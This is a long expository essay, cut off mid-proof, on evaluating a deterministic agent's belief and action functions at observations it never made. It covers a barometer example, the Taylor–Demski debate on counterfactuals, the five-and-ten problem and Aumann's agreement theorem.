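# What would I do if I observed something else? Evaluating deterministic belief and action functions at other observations

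## Belief functions, action functions and the question asked of them

A deterministic agent always responds to the same information in the same way. Decision theorists can therefore describe it with a belief function, which maps each possible observation to the beliefs the agent would then hold, and an action function, which maps each possible observation to the act it would then perform. Both functions also cover observations that the agent never makes, which raises the question "What would I do if I observed something else?" Statisticians face a version of this question when they decide how to analyse an experiment before the data come in, and game theorists face one when they ask how a player would move at a position that play never reaches.

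*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972) defines a *state* as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. An *event* is a set of states. The *prior*, written P, gives the agent's probabilities for the states before it observes anything. An *observation* is the information the agent receives before it acts. We write o for the observation it received and o′ for another it might have received. The *belief function* B maps each observation to the probabilities the agent then assigns. (Dempster and Shafer's theory of evidence uses the same name for something else.) For an agent that updates by conditioning, B(o) gives an event E the probability P(E and o) / P(o). The *action function* A maps each observation to the act the agent then performs. A *policy* is any assignment of an act to every observation, so A is the policy the agent has.

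"Deterministic" means that B and A each return a single value for each observation. Wald (1950) made the same distinction in *Statistical Decision Functions*. His non-randomized decision function is single-valued, while a randomized one returns a probability distribution from which a chance mechanism picks the decision. The world need not be deterministic. An agent that becomes 75 per cent sure of rain whenever it reads "low" has a deterministic belief function even if the weather is random. For its action function to be deterministic too, the agent needs a fixed rule for choosing between equally good acts.

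The observation also has to include everything the act depends on. *Agents and Environments*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a program that buys toilet paper for a household. It orders four dozen rolls if fewer than five dozen are in stock and the price is below 90 per cent of its 20-day average, one dozen if fewer than a dozen are in stock, and otherwise none. Someone who logged only the day's price and stock would see different orders on days when both were the same, and might think the program was random. If o also includes the remembered prices, the order is a function of o.

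The action function A need not be computed from the belief function B. *Remarks on statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) separates rules that go from data straight to a decision from rules that first draw a conclusion about the world, and counts both as decision functions. *Acting with Reasoning*, from the same textbook, describes an extreme case of the first kind, a purely reactive system, which maps what it senses to an action without updating any internal state. Such a system has an A(o′) but no meaningful B(o′). An outsider could still write down a B for it, but this would prove little, because *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) shows that every system with inputs and outputs admits some interpretation in terms of belief-like and desire-like states, possibly a trivial one. The agent in the example below does use its beliefs to choose an action. *Agents Over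 Cartesian World Models*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, splits this process into an "orient" map, from observation to internal state, and a "decide" map, from internal state to action. B is the "orient" map, and A is the "orient" map followed by the "decide" map.

### A barometer with two readings

Out of every 100 mornings like this one, 40 turn out rainy and 60 dry. The agent has a barometer that reads "low" on 30 of the 40 rainy mornings and 10 of the 60 dry ones, and "high" on the rest. The agent can take an umbrella, which is worth 7 in any weather, or leave it at home, which is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a rainy one.

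| Reading | Rainy mornings | Dry mornings | Probability of rain | Worth of taking | Worth of leaving | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 30 | 10 | 30/40 = 0.75 | 7 | 2.5 | take |
| high | 10 | 50 | 10/60 ≈ 0.17 | 7 | 8.33 | leave |

If p is the probability of rain, leaving the umbrella is worth 10(1 − p), which is more than 7 exactly when p is below 0.3. Without a barometer, the agent would use its prior of 0.4 and take the umbrella. With a barometer, A(low) is "take" and A(high) is "leave".

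This morning the agent reads "high" and leaves the umbrella at home. What would it have done on "low"? It would have taken it. The agent can look this up in the table or, lacking a table, put "low" through the same steps as the real reading: 30 out of 40 is 0.75, which exceeds 0.3, so take. Nothing in that calculation uses the fact that the needle stood at "high". (Whether the result is a fact about the agent, or only about a table that describes it, is a further question.)

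The 0.75 is the probability of rain the agent would have assigned on reading "low". It has no bearing on this morning's weather. Pushing the needle down with a finger would not cause rain, and the chance of rain today would stay at one in six. An agent that saw the finger would have made a different observation, one that is not in the table.

### Changing the input and changing the output

The question just answered, what A(o′) is when the agent in fact observed o, is an *input counterfactual*. The function stays fixed and the input varies. An *output counterfactual* is about what would follow if the agent still observed o but A(o) were a different act. With the barometer at "high", the output counterfactual is "what if I had taken the umbrella anyway?", and the answer is an outcome worth 7 instead of a prospect worth 8.33.

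Ordinary English often blurs the two, and confusing them can lead to bad choices. This agent takes its umbrella only on "low" mornings. A friend who knows this, and hears only that the agent took it, will infer a "low" reading and put rain at 0.75. The inference about the reading is sound, but it is useless for choosing an act. If the agent reasons like the friend on a morning when the barometer reads "low", it will note that leaving the umbrella goes with "high" readings, which go with dry weather, and so value leaving at 8.33 instead of 2.5. It then walks out without an umbrella into a 75 per cent chance of rain, because it let the input change while varying the output.

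Holding the input fixed also creates a problem. The function A applied to "high" yields "leave", so it is contradictory to suppose that the same function yields a different act for the same input. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, a forum post on how a program should reason about acts it does not perform, argues that this imagined world is logically incoherent and that one can reason about it only so far before reaching the contradiction. The post suggests instead treating the alternatives as the agent's own uncertainty about what it will do, or supposing that a different act comes with different source code. An agent that is still choosing can usually ignore this problem, because it compares 7 with 8.33 before it has settled which act A(high) is.

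The input counterfactual avoids that contradiction because "the barometer reads low" is a coherent supposition with a prior probability of 0.4, and the function has a value for that reading.

### Judging before and after the reading

The example has four states: rain with "low", dry with "low", rain with "high" and dry with "high". The barometer reading divides them into two cells, one for "low" and one for "high". The agent learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states within it. Such a division is called an *information partition*. Savage treats an observation as assigning a value to every state. If there are finitely many values, this is equivalent to a partition into the sets of states that share a value. Game theorists represent the cells in game trees as information sets, which are groups of positions that a player cannot tell apart when they have to move.

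The partition limits which policies are possible. Two acts and four states allow sixteen assignments of acts to states, but only four assign the same act to all states in the same cell. The other twelve would have the agent take the umbrella in one state and leave it in another that it cannot tell from the first. Wald included this restriction in his definition of a decision function, whose value may not depend on measurements that the experimenter has not made.

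An *ex ante* judgement rates a policy by the prior, before any observation. The four policies of the example come out as follows:

- take on "low", leave on "high": 7.8
- always take: 7
- always leave: 6
- leave on "low", take on "high": 5.2

An *interim* judgement is made after the actual observation o and rates acts by B(o). After this morning's barometer reading of "high", leaving the umbrella is worth 8.33 and taking it is worth 7, and the act assigned to "low" no longer affects the judgement. The agent's own policy and the policy of always leaving the umbrella are therefore equally good in the interim, although their ex ante values differ by 1.8.

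That might look like trouble, but in this example the two judgements never recommend different acts. The ex ante worth of a policy is a sum with one term for each reading, the probability of the reading times the worth of the act assigned to it:

0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 8.33 = 7.8

Each act appears in only one term, so picking the best act for each reading separately also picks the best policy. Savage's general rule is that the agent assigns to each cell of positive probability the act with the highest expected utility given that cell, and may assign any act to a cell of probability zero. In his example, a shopper may buy up to three pounds of grapes after a taste with five possible results. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 policies, but the shopper can find the best one with five comparisons, each between the four possible amounts for one taste result. The best policy is to buy 0, 1, 1, 2 or 3 pounds as the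 taste improves.

Savage treated the choice of a whole policy as a single decision and summed this up with the proverb "Look before you leap". He also thought the principle "utterly ridiculous" if carried to its limit, since nobody could plan a picnic that way, let alone a life. He defended it by arguing that people who make decisions as they arise are applying the same principle to a smaller world.

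### Where the functions came from

The idea of an agent as a function from information to acts comes from game theory. John von Neumann, who first published on the subject in 1928, and Oskar Morgenstern, his co-author on *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), reduced a game of many moves to one choice per player. Each player picks a strategy, a set of instructions for every contingency that the player could hand to a double or a machine before the game begins. A strategy in this sense is a policy. It has to cover even positions that never arise, because the double can't consult the player during the game.

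Wald carried the idea into statistics. He had outlined a theory of decision functions for single-stage experiments in 1939, and by 1945 he had recognized the connection with games. His 1950 book describes a game in which Nature chooses the true probability distribution and the experimenter chooses a decision function. In one of his examples, an inspector must accept or reject a factory lot with an unknown share of defective units, based on a sample. The decision function specifies the verdict for every sample the inspector could draw, and may also specify whether to draw more. The econometrics centre cemmap describes Wald's function as one from "potentially available data" to feasible actions. The data need only be potentially available, so we can evaluate the function at o′ even though o′ was not observed.

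Savage supplied the states and the acts. His acts are functions from states to consequences. For example, breaking a sixth egg into a bowl that already holds five is an act that yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. An action function maps observations to acts in this sense. Each state determines an observation, the action function assigns an act to that observation, and that act has a consequence in that state. Savage calls the resulting function from states to consequences a derived act. The figure of 7.8 is the expected utility of a derived act.

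### When the question is easy

The agent found A(low) with one division and one comparison. It could do so because it knew its own function, because the reading "low" had positive probability, and because nobody else cared about the answer.

Knowledge of the function is the most natural of these to assume. Savage's idealized person cannot be uncertain about a decidable mathematical proposition. Savage lists the digits of π among the things a person might be unsure of, but remarks that anyone could in principle settle them by thinking hard enough. If A is a known rule, A(o′) is like a digit of π. Actual agents may not know their rule. For example, people who are sure they would take the umbrella sometimes forget it. Other agents may know their rule but find that running it takes too much computation.

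The problem can also be the input. A needle stuck halfway between "low" and "high" matches no row of the table. The table also has no row for the information that the barometer shows one reading or the other, which is weaker than anything the agent could learn by looking at it. In other cases the row exists, but the prior assigns it no mornings, so the formula for B gives zero divided by zero. Savage's remark that the choice there is immaterial is correct about the policy's value, but it doesn't help an agent that sees such a reading. In games, the player's own strategy can give a position probability zero.

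Suppose a neighbour pays the agent 4 on every "high" morning if she predicts that it would leave the umbrella for her to borrow on a "low" morning. She is a *predictor*, a party whose conduct depends on what the agent would do on some observation. Always leaving the umbrella is now worth 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 8.4 ex ante, more than the 7.8 of the old policy, yet on the interim evaluation an agent that reads "low" still does better to take it. The payoff on "high" mornings now depends on the act assigned to "low", so the ex ante sum no longer splits into terms that each depend on the act at one observation. Similarly, in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, choosing an action and choosing a whole decision function lead to the same behaviour while only causal effects count, but can lead to different behaviour once other dependences on the function count too. Which of the two the agent should then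 follow is a matter of policy choice. The neighbour might also set the needle herself, according to what she predicts. The numbers of "low" and "high" mornings, 40 and 60 so far, would then change with the function that the agent is trying to evaluate.

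## Whether there is a fact about what a deterministic agent would do on another input

On "high" mornings, the neighbour pays the agent if she predicts that it would leave the umbrella behind on a "low" morning. No "low" reading occurs on a "high" morning, so nothing the agent does that day can confirm or refute her prediction. Jessica Taylor and Abram Demski disagreed about whether any fact makes such claims true or false, in the comments under Taylor's post *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*.

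Taylor's post was about output counterfactuals. One of her two alternatives, which she called counterfactual nonrealism, is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. While the agent is still unsure what it will do, it can reason with sentences like "if I take act X, then Q follows". Demski objected to the kind of "if" she had in mind. His objection also applies to inputs, because an agent that plans for several observations needs sentences like "if I observe o′, I do a", and there is more than one way to write them.

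### Three ways to write the answer

The *material conditional*, o′ → a, is false only when o′ occurs and the agent does something other than a. On a morning when the barometer reads high, "if the barometer reads low, I take the umbrella" and "if the barometer reads low, I leave the umbrella" are therefore both true, as is any other material conditional with the same antecedent.

The *conditional probability* P(a given o′) is undefined once the agent has read "high" and is certain of it, because "low" then has probability zero. The agent could use its prior instead, but P(a given o′) would then be its prediction of its own behavior. If it believed it forgot the umbrella on one in ten "low" mornings, P(take given low) would be 0.9, while A(low) is either "take" or "leave".

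The third notation is the functional one, A(o′) = a, which the barometer example has used all along.

Demski proposed as a test that a real counterfactual can be true or false regardless of whether its condition holds. The material conditional fails because it is automatically true when its condition is false. The conditional probability also fails because it is undefined in that case, though Demski thought a nonrealist might like it even better than the material conditional. The statement A(low) = take passes, because an agent that has already seen "high" can still wonder whether A(low) is "take" or "leave", and only one is correct. Demski concluded that anyone who writes the agent as a function has already accepted counterfactuals. If the agent is a computer program, the function contains all the information about what it would do on other observations.

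He illustrated this with counterfactual mugging, a problem in which how a predictor acts depends on what the agent would have done if a coin had landed the other way. A realist thinks the predictor's answer can be correct, while a nonrealist accepts only that the predictor does some calculation and denies that there is a correct way to do it. The umbrella's owner would have to say the same about the neighbour, that she has a method but no method is better than another at finding out what the agent would do on "low".

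Taylor had compared the question with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is an ordinary conditional, which anyone who knows that Kennedy was shot should accept. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a counterfactual, and requires a second assassin to have been waiting. She thought that conditioning on A(o′) = a was like the first sentence. After Demski put his test to her, she agreed with him about cases where the observation is itself a logical fact. But when the observation is a sensory input, she said, A(o′) = a is just a logical fact and involves no logical counterfactual. She had only wanted to avoid suppositions that contradict logic, and did not object to a causal account of how a machine runs its code. Demski accepted this.

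Demski and Taylor held similar views under different labels. Both think A(low) has a value on a "high" morning, which Demski counts as realism about counterfactuals and Taylor treats as something like arithmetic. Taylor's exception covers few cases, because barometer readings and most other things an agent observes are sensory inputs. A robot that reads its own source code arguably does fall under the exception. If it found different code, a different program would be running, and it would be unclear whose response we were asking about.

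### The happy dance

Demski had shown in an earlier post, *The Happy Dance Problem*, that the choice of notation can change what an agent does. An agent may receive a pile of money, and if it does, it can do a happy dance, which it finds embarrassing. Money without a dance is worth $1,000, money with a dance is worth $900, and no money is worth nothing. The agent's prior assigns probability 0.5 to no money, 0.1 to money without a dance and 0.4 to money with a dance, so it expects that it would probably dance if it received the money.

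Dancing brings no money, so the agent should keep still. Suppose it compares the two policies ex ante by conditioning its prior on the material conditional that represents each one. "Money → dance" rules out money without a dance, and "money → no dance" rules out money with a dance. In each case, the remaining probabilities increase proportionally.

| Outcome | Worth | Prior | Given "money → dance" | Given "money → no dance" |
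|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money | $0 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.833 |
| Money, no dance | $1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Money, dance | $900 | 0.4 | 0.444 | 0 |
| Expected worth | | $460 | $400 | $167 |

By this reckoning the agent should dance, because refusing seems to lower the probability of receiving the money from 0.5 to 0.167, while dancing seems to lower it only to 0.444. Both policies therefore look worse than the prior expected value of $460. This would be impossible if exactly one of the two conditionals were true in every case. But both are true whenever there is no money, so conditioning on either one rules out none of the no-money cases.

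The effect is general. Let q be the prior probability that the agent observes o′ and does something other than a. Then

P(o′ given o′ → a) = (P(o′) − q) / (1 − q),

which is lower than P(o′) whenever q is above zero and P(o′) is below one. Conditioning on the conditional counts against the observation itself, and it does so more heavily the less the agent expected to do a.

A similar puzzle in philosophy concerns learning a conditional from someone else. In a version that McNamara (2024) discusses, a captain tells a soldier, Judy, that if she is in Red Territory, she is in Headquarters Company Territory. It seems she should condition on the material conditional. But if she began with equal probabilities for Red and not Red, and for the two companies' areas within Red, doing so lowers her probability of being in Red from a half to a third, even though the captain said nothing about whether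 she was there.

Demski's post solves the happy dance problem by introducing an "observation counterfactual", a statement of what the agent's code does on a given input, which is true or false even if that input never arrives. A(money) = dance is such a statement. The no-money half of the prior must then be divided between agents that would dance and agents that wouldn't. If the policy has no influence on the money, this division matches the one in the money cases, four-fifths of which involve dancing. Within the no-money half, would-be dancers therefore get probability 0.4 and the others 0.1. Conditioning on either policy now leaves the probability of money at 0.5. The dancing policy is worth $450 and the policy of keeping still $500. Their average, weighted by the probability of each policy, equals the prior's $460, as it should.

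But the 0.4 and 0.1 came from an added assumption. The original prior covers only observations and acts, so it does not determine how to divide the no-money cases between agents that would dance on seeing money and agents that wouldn't. If a fairly reliable but fallible predictor gave the money to agents it expected to dance on seeing it, most of the no-money cases would belong to agents that wouldn't dance, even though the three numbers in the prior could be the same. An earlier proposal set P(dance given money) to one or zero and left the probability of money unchanged. It gives the right answer in the happy dance case but the wrong one with such a predictor. Demski concedes that it is unclear where an agent would get its beliefs about the connection between policy and money.

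Taylor replied that an agent deciding whether to dance should already have updated on the money. That update rules out the no-money outcomes, so conditioning on "money → dance" is the same as conditioning on the dance, and the agent compares $900 with $1,000. Demski agreed that this avoids the problem. But it does so only for an agent that evaluates its options after making the observation, and the question was how to compare policies before making it.

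Another commenter asked how an agent that would never dance could have a prior that gives dancing 0.4. Demski admitted that this was a serious issue with the example, but a better-informed prior doesn't necessarily help. If the agent is certain that it would dance, conditioning on "money → no dance" leaves only the no-money outcome, so keeping still looks worthless and dancing is worth $450, which confirms the agent's expectation. If the agent is instead certain that it would keep still, that expectation also confirms itself, and keeping still is worth $500. The agent could pick the better of the two, but only with more than a probability distribution over observations and acts, which was the point of the post.

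### Which function a system computes

Taylor's reply takes the function A as given. This causes no problem for a written program, but for a physical object someone has to say which function it computes, and that is difficult if the object only ever receives one input.

Suppose the barometer is stuck at "high" and the agent leaves the umbrella at home every morning of its life. Two of the four policies fit this record: always leaving the umbrella, and taking it on "low" but leaving it on "high". With two acts and ten readings that never occur, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies would fit, and more "high" mornings would not rule any of them out.

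Inspecting the agent's internals might settle what it would do. If it contains a circuit that divides 30 by 40 when a "low" signal comes in, and another that compares the result with 0.3, an engineer can trace the signal and report that the agent would take the umbrella. But this trace still relies on counterfactuals, now about what each part would do if it received a signal that it never receives. So Demski's point holds for physical systems. To say that an object computes A is to make claims about what it would do in other conditions. I see little reason to worry about this. Engineers make the same kind of claim about a fire alarm that has never gone off, and they have good evidence for it because they have seen parts of the same type respond in other devices.

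The question is harder when it is unclear what the inputs are, or whether the object is an agent at all. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels, and he stands outside it. Emmy has no such function, because she is part of her environment and has no well-defined input and output channels. If the barometer is part of the agent, then the agent's input is air pressure and "low" is one of its internal states. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how to separate algorithms from the physical processes that implement them, particularly when a second copy is in a foreign programming language or deliberately obscured. They also ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it, which gives the same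 output whatever happens to it, is an agent.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek distinguishes two readings of "the agent's decision algorithm". It can mean whichever algorithm the agent runs in the situation under discussion (the *de dicto* reading) or the particular function that it actually runs (the *de re* reading). The logical part of the answer is that this particular function returns "take" on "low", which is a mathematical fact. It is contingent that the agent runs this function, since it might have run another. The neighbour has to get both right, and she can be certain of the arithmetic but mistaken about the agent, for instance because she doesn't know that the agent has a loose wire on the "low" side.

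The agent may be in the same position with respect to itself. Kocurek thinks most agents cannot introspect on their own decision-making, so they are unsure which function they run. Artificial agents that can read their source code may be an exception.

### The past or the laws

In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the state of the world long ago together determine where the needle stood this morning. If it had stood at "low", the distant past or the laws would have had to be different. Dorr illustrates this puzzle in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* with the example of a blink. It is natural to suppose that if you had blinked one more time just now, the distant past would have been the same, and also that the laws would still have been true. If determinism is true, these suppositions can't both be right.

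David Lewis gave up the assumption that our laws would still hold. On his account, the world to consider matches ours until shortly before the "low" reading, when a small event contrary to our laws, a "small miracle", changes the course of events. Dorr rejects such miracles and accepts a different past. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, tries to keep both the intuition that the laws would still hold and the intuition that the past would have been the same. He argues that both appear true when we hold fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice, and he develops a theory of counterfactuals based on interventions to accommodate them. Wolfgang Schwarz sets out the theory in a blog post, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, and says he is not convinced.

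The value of A(low) is the same whichever side of this argument is right. A miracle in the needle would produce a "low" reading on a dry morning, as would pushing the needle with a finger. A miracle higher up in the atmosphere, or a different past, could bring real low pressure and real rain. If the agent sees only the reading, it assigns rain 0.75 and takes the umbrella in all these cases. This assumes that the change doesn't alter the agent. If the past were so different that somebody had built the agent to another design, the reading would be the input to a different function.

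Output counterfactuals cannot keep the change outside the agent in this way. If the barometer still reads "high" and the agent takes the umbrella, something has to be different in the agent, its history or the laws that govern it. This is a problem for *causal decision theory*, which rates an act by what would happen if the agent performed it. As Schwarz's post *Decision-making under determinism* explains, the agent should hold fixed everything outside its causal control so that mere correlations don't mislead it. But the past and the laws are outside its control, and under determinism they already settle what it does.

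McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, notes that several authors have turned this into counterexamples. In one, from Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), the theory implies that you should deny Newtonian physics, however confident you are that it is true. An agent wants only to speak the truth, and must either affirm or deny Newton's laws. If the laws are true and the agent denies them, it speaks falsely, but it would also have spoken falsely by affirming them, because a miracle would then have made them false. If the laws are true and the agent affirms them, it speaks truly, but a denial would also have been true, for the same reason. The two acts therefore tie if the laws are true, and denial is better if they are false. Since denial is never worse and sometimes better, the theory favors it even for an agent with only the slightest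 doubt about the laws.

In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz agrees that the right choice is to affirm laws one has strong evidence for. He writes that Dorr's view gives this result, with some drawbacks, and that so does a proposal developed by Williamson, Sandgren and himself, which allows impossible worlds where the laws hold and the agent still acts differently. One could also deny that the case is a genuine decision problem. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) respond by separating counterfactuals that are relevant to deliberation from those that are not. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco answers a related dilemma by treating the laws as predictors of what the agent will do.

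None of these papers disputes that the agent can choose, but they disagree about what to hold fixed while it does. To evaluate the input counterfactual, we need to settle that disagreement only if the change extends to the agent itself.

### Five and ten

Output counterfactuals also cause trouble without any physics. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The universe is a program U that pays whatever the agent takes. The agent is a program A, here with no input, that knows the source code of both A and U. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A takes 5, U pays x, and if A takes 10, U pays y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

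Given enough time to search, the agent takes the $5, even though the $10 bill is worth more. To see why, let S be the sentence "if A takes 5, U pays 5, and if A takes 10, U pays 0", with "if" as the material conditional.

1. Suppose that S is provable. The agent's search then finds the proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the 5.
2. If the agent takes the 5, the universe pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
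3. If the agent takes the 5, "A takes 10" is false, so the second half of S is true as well, whatever it says about the payment.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's proof system can itself prove this, because steps 1 to 3 use only the source code of the two programs.
5. *Löb's theorem* states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S", it can prove S. So S is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

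The agent has made no logical error. It believes that taking the $10 would pay nothing, which is true as a material conditional because the agent takes the $5. Searching longer doesn't help, since it only makes the agent more certain to find the proof. Step 3 relies on the fact that a material conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false, which is also why "if the barometer reads low, I leave the umbrella" was true on a "high" morning.

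Applying Löb's theorem to a search of limited length requires a bounded form of the theorem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states one and uses it to show that two copies of a program will cooperate if the program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will. Each copy's hypothesis that its opponent will cooperate is true only if its own search succeeds, and by the bounded theorem both searches succeed when the limit is high enough. The self-fulfilling proof has a good outcome here, so whether such proofs are harmful seems to depend on what they prove.

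*Embedded Agency* considers several repairs. The agent could accept any proof about the payments and look for short ones first. It would then take the $10 here, but in a universe that is harder to predict, the shortest proof may be spurious. The agent could instead be uncertain about its own hardware. But if it almost always goes left, it might then reason that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and avoid going right because that would mean it was insane. A third option is to sometimes try each act unpredictably and learn from the results. This often works, but an unpredictable act may have different consequences from the same act done routinely. For example, a security guard might get away with a random theft, but might never have been hired if the employer could see that he would steal routinely.

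Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that many standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and presents two alternatives that avoid Löb's theorem.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that agents need a theory of *counterpossibles*, which are counterfactuals with logically impossible conditions. On the standard account, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in all the closest possible worlds where its condition holds. An impossible condition holds in no possible world, so this account makes every counterpossible trivially true. Yet some counterpossibles seem better than others. Mathematicians could imagine how the internet's cryptography would fail if P were equal to NP (roughly, if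 every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve), and their reasoning would still seem correct if somebody proved that P and NP were not equal.

Their first attempt gives the agent's algorithm its own node in a graph of the world and changes that node's output. They don't know how to construct such a graph in general, or how changing one algorithm's output should affect other algorithms that resemble it without referring to it. Their second attempt searches for proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, trying each act for each outcome, until it can prove that some act implies the outcome.

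The proof search can also overvalue an act that the agent doesn't take, whereas the five-and-ten agent undervalued one. Suppose that the acts High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and that the agent under evaluation is a program that always returns Low. This program provably does not return Med, so "If it returns Med, the outcome is 3" is provable too. If the search checks Med before High, it therefore recommends Med.

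The error disappears when the search procedure evaluates itself. If it could prove that it would not take some act, it could also prove that this act led to the best outcome. It would then have to return either that act, contradicting its proof, or another act that it had proved to lead to the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein are still troubled that the procedure fails with other programs. They ask "Which laws of logic, precisely, are violated" if a deterministic algorithm returns something other than what it returns, and they are not sure that the question is meaningful.

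Kocurek is more hopeful. On the *de dicto* reading, an agent that asks what would happen if its algorithm chose differently can imagine running another algorithm, which is possible. Counterpossibles arise only if the agent is certain which function it runs and would remain certain under the supposition. For that case he favours reinterpreting the words of the supposition, though he admits that which interpretations are reasonable depends on context. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explicitly relies on a chosen method. It defines an equilibrium for agents whose policies may be functionally related, and judges their deviations by "a commonly agreed upon method for evaluating counterfactual behaviors".

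### Different code for a different act

Taylor's second alternative, *policy-dependent source code*, is meant to make output counterfactuals as coherent as input counterfactuals. She imagines a robot that learns that its source code is "A", takes act X, and later wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. The same code can't produce two different policies, so Taylor argues that if the robot had taken Y, its code would have been different, say "B", and it would have seen "B" when it looked.

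On this view, what the robot sees depends on its whole policy, including its later acts. Taylor accepts that this breaks the usual assumption that observations depend only on earlier acts. In exchange, the view avoids the problem of the spurious proof. The five-and-ten agent can prove that code A takes the $5, but it believes it would have different code if it took the $10, so it can't infer from the proof what taking the $10 would pay.

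Demski thought that this only moved the contradiction further back. If the programmers wrote A, then a world with B has to be one in which they wrote something else, and there must be a reason for that too. Taylor agreed that the supposition has implications for the past, but expected it to lead to different laws, different initial conditions, different random events or a different location for the agent, rather than to a contradiction. These differences include both options that philosophers face over the blink.

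His main objection was that such worlds are a poor guide to action. Suppose an agent's programming makes it go left, after a lifetime in which going left always yielded 10. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine a world in which its program goes right despite all that experience. The most probable such world may be very different from the real one. Perhaps programs like that exist only in worlds where choices between 5 and 10 are extremely rare and going right is likely to yield 100. The agent would then go right because it expects 100, and in the real world it would get 5.

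Taylor answered that it is at least as strange to imagine an optimizer's code making it go right when left is obviously best. If an agent goes right, we would naturally conclude that it isn't a pure optimizer. Its code might, for instance, contain an exception for the hundredth turn.

Demski built his next example from such exceptions. It uses a series of programs, the Nth of which goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. The worlds that produce these programs vary a good deal, and a tenth of them offer far more than the real world ever could. By about N = 10, one of the programs probably comes from such a world. When the real agent has gone left on more than 90 per cent of its turns, going right would make it look like that program, so it goes right until its share of left turns has fallen again. It therefore never learns to go left more than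 90 per cent of the time, although it should easily learn to go left always in this problem. Demski warned that he was "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason.

Taylor replied that there are three ways to explain an optimizer going right: right really is best by its utility function, it has a different utility function, or it doesn't maximize one at all. Holding the code fixed, as logical counterfactuals do, leaves only the first explanation, which she considered the strangest. She acknowledged that her view resembles evidential decision theory, which rates an act by what it indicates about the world, since both treat the sort of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy. This resemblance seems to me the weak point. The friend who inferred rain from the umbrella also treated an act as evidence about the world, and an agent that chose its acts on that basis got wet.

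Demski came to find the idea more plausible but still expected it to fail on this problem. Taylor did not claim to have a finished theory. She argued for pursuing the idea because she saw the contradiction in logical counterfactuals as a strong obstacle to ever completing a theory of them, and she saw no such obstacle for this idea.

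## Decision functions applied to information the agent could not have

The barometer agent's table has no row for the information that the needle is at either "low" or "high". The formula for B still returns the prior of 0.4 for that input, which implies taking the umbrella. But it isn't obvious that the agent would ever hold this belief after looking at the barometer.

Before evaluating a function at another input, one has to check that the input is in its domain, which is easy to forget. In the 1980s, two economists extended a theorem about disagreement from probabilities to decisions, and their proof relied on what people would do with information they could never have.

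### Aumann's theorem

A fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal, even if the two people have quite different information.

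One of Aumann's examples has two people, here called Ann and Ben, and four equally likely states, here numbered 1 to 4. The event E is {1, 4}. Ann can tell whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Ben can tell only whether the state is 4.

| Person | Cell | Probability of E |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | {1, 2} | 1/2 |
| Ann | {3, 4} | 1/2 |
| Ben | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| Ben | {4} | 1 |

If the state is 1, Ann gives E a probability of 1/2, Ben gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's number. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the numbers are not common knowledge. Ben can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 Ann could not rule out state 4, so she would not know whether Ben's probability was 1/3 or 1.

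Ann and Ben now take turns announcing their probabilities for E. Ann says "1/2". Ben learns nothing from this, since she would have said it in every state. Ben says "1/3", which rules out state 4. Ann still has {1, 2}, so she repeats "1/2". Ben can now rule out state 3, because in that state Ann would have known by now that E was false and said "0". He is left with {1, 2} and changes his probability to 1/2. Aumann's result implies that such exchanges continue until the two probabilities are equal.

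Ben could learn from the second "1/2" only because he knew what Ann would have said in another cell, so he needed to know her belief function, not just its present value. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem doesn't mention. Two of them are that the agents have common knowledge of which prior they share, and common knowledge that both update by conditioning.

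The proof expresses common knowledge in terms of partitions. Let M be the set of states that can be reached from the true state by repeatedly moving to a state that Ann or Ben can't tell apart from the current one. M is a union of Ann's cells and also a union of Ben's cells, and a fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds at every state in M. In the example, 1 leads to 3 through Ben's cell and 3 leads to 4 through Ann's, so M contains all four states.

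1. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's probability for E is q. Then it is q in each of her cells C within M, so P(E and C) = q × P(C).
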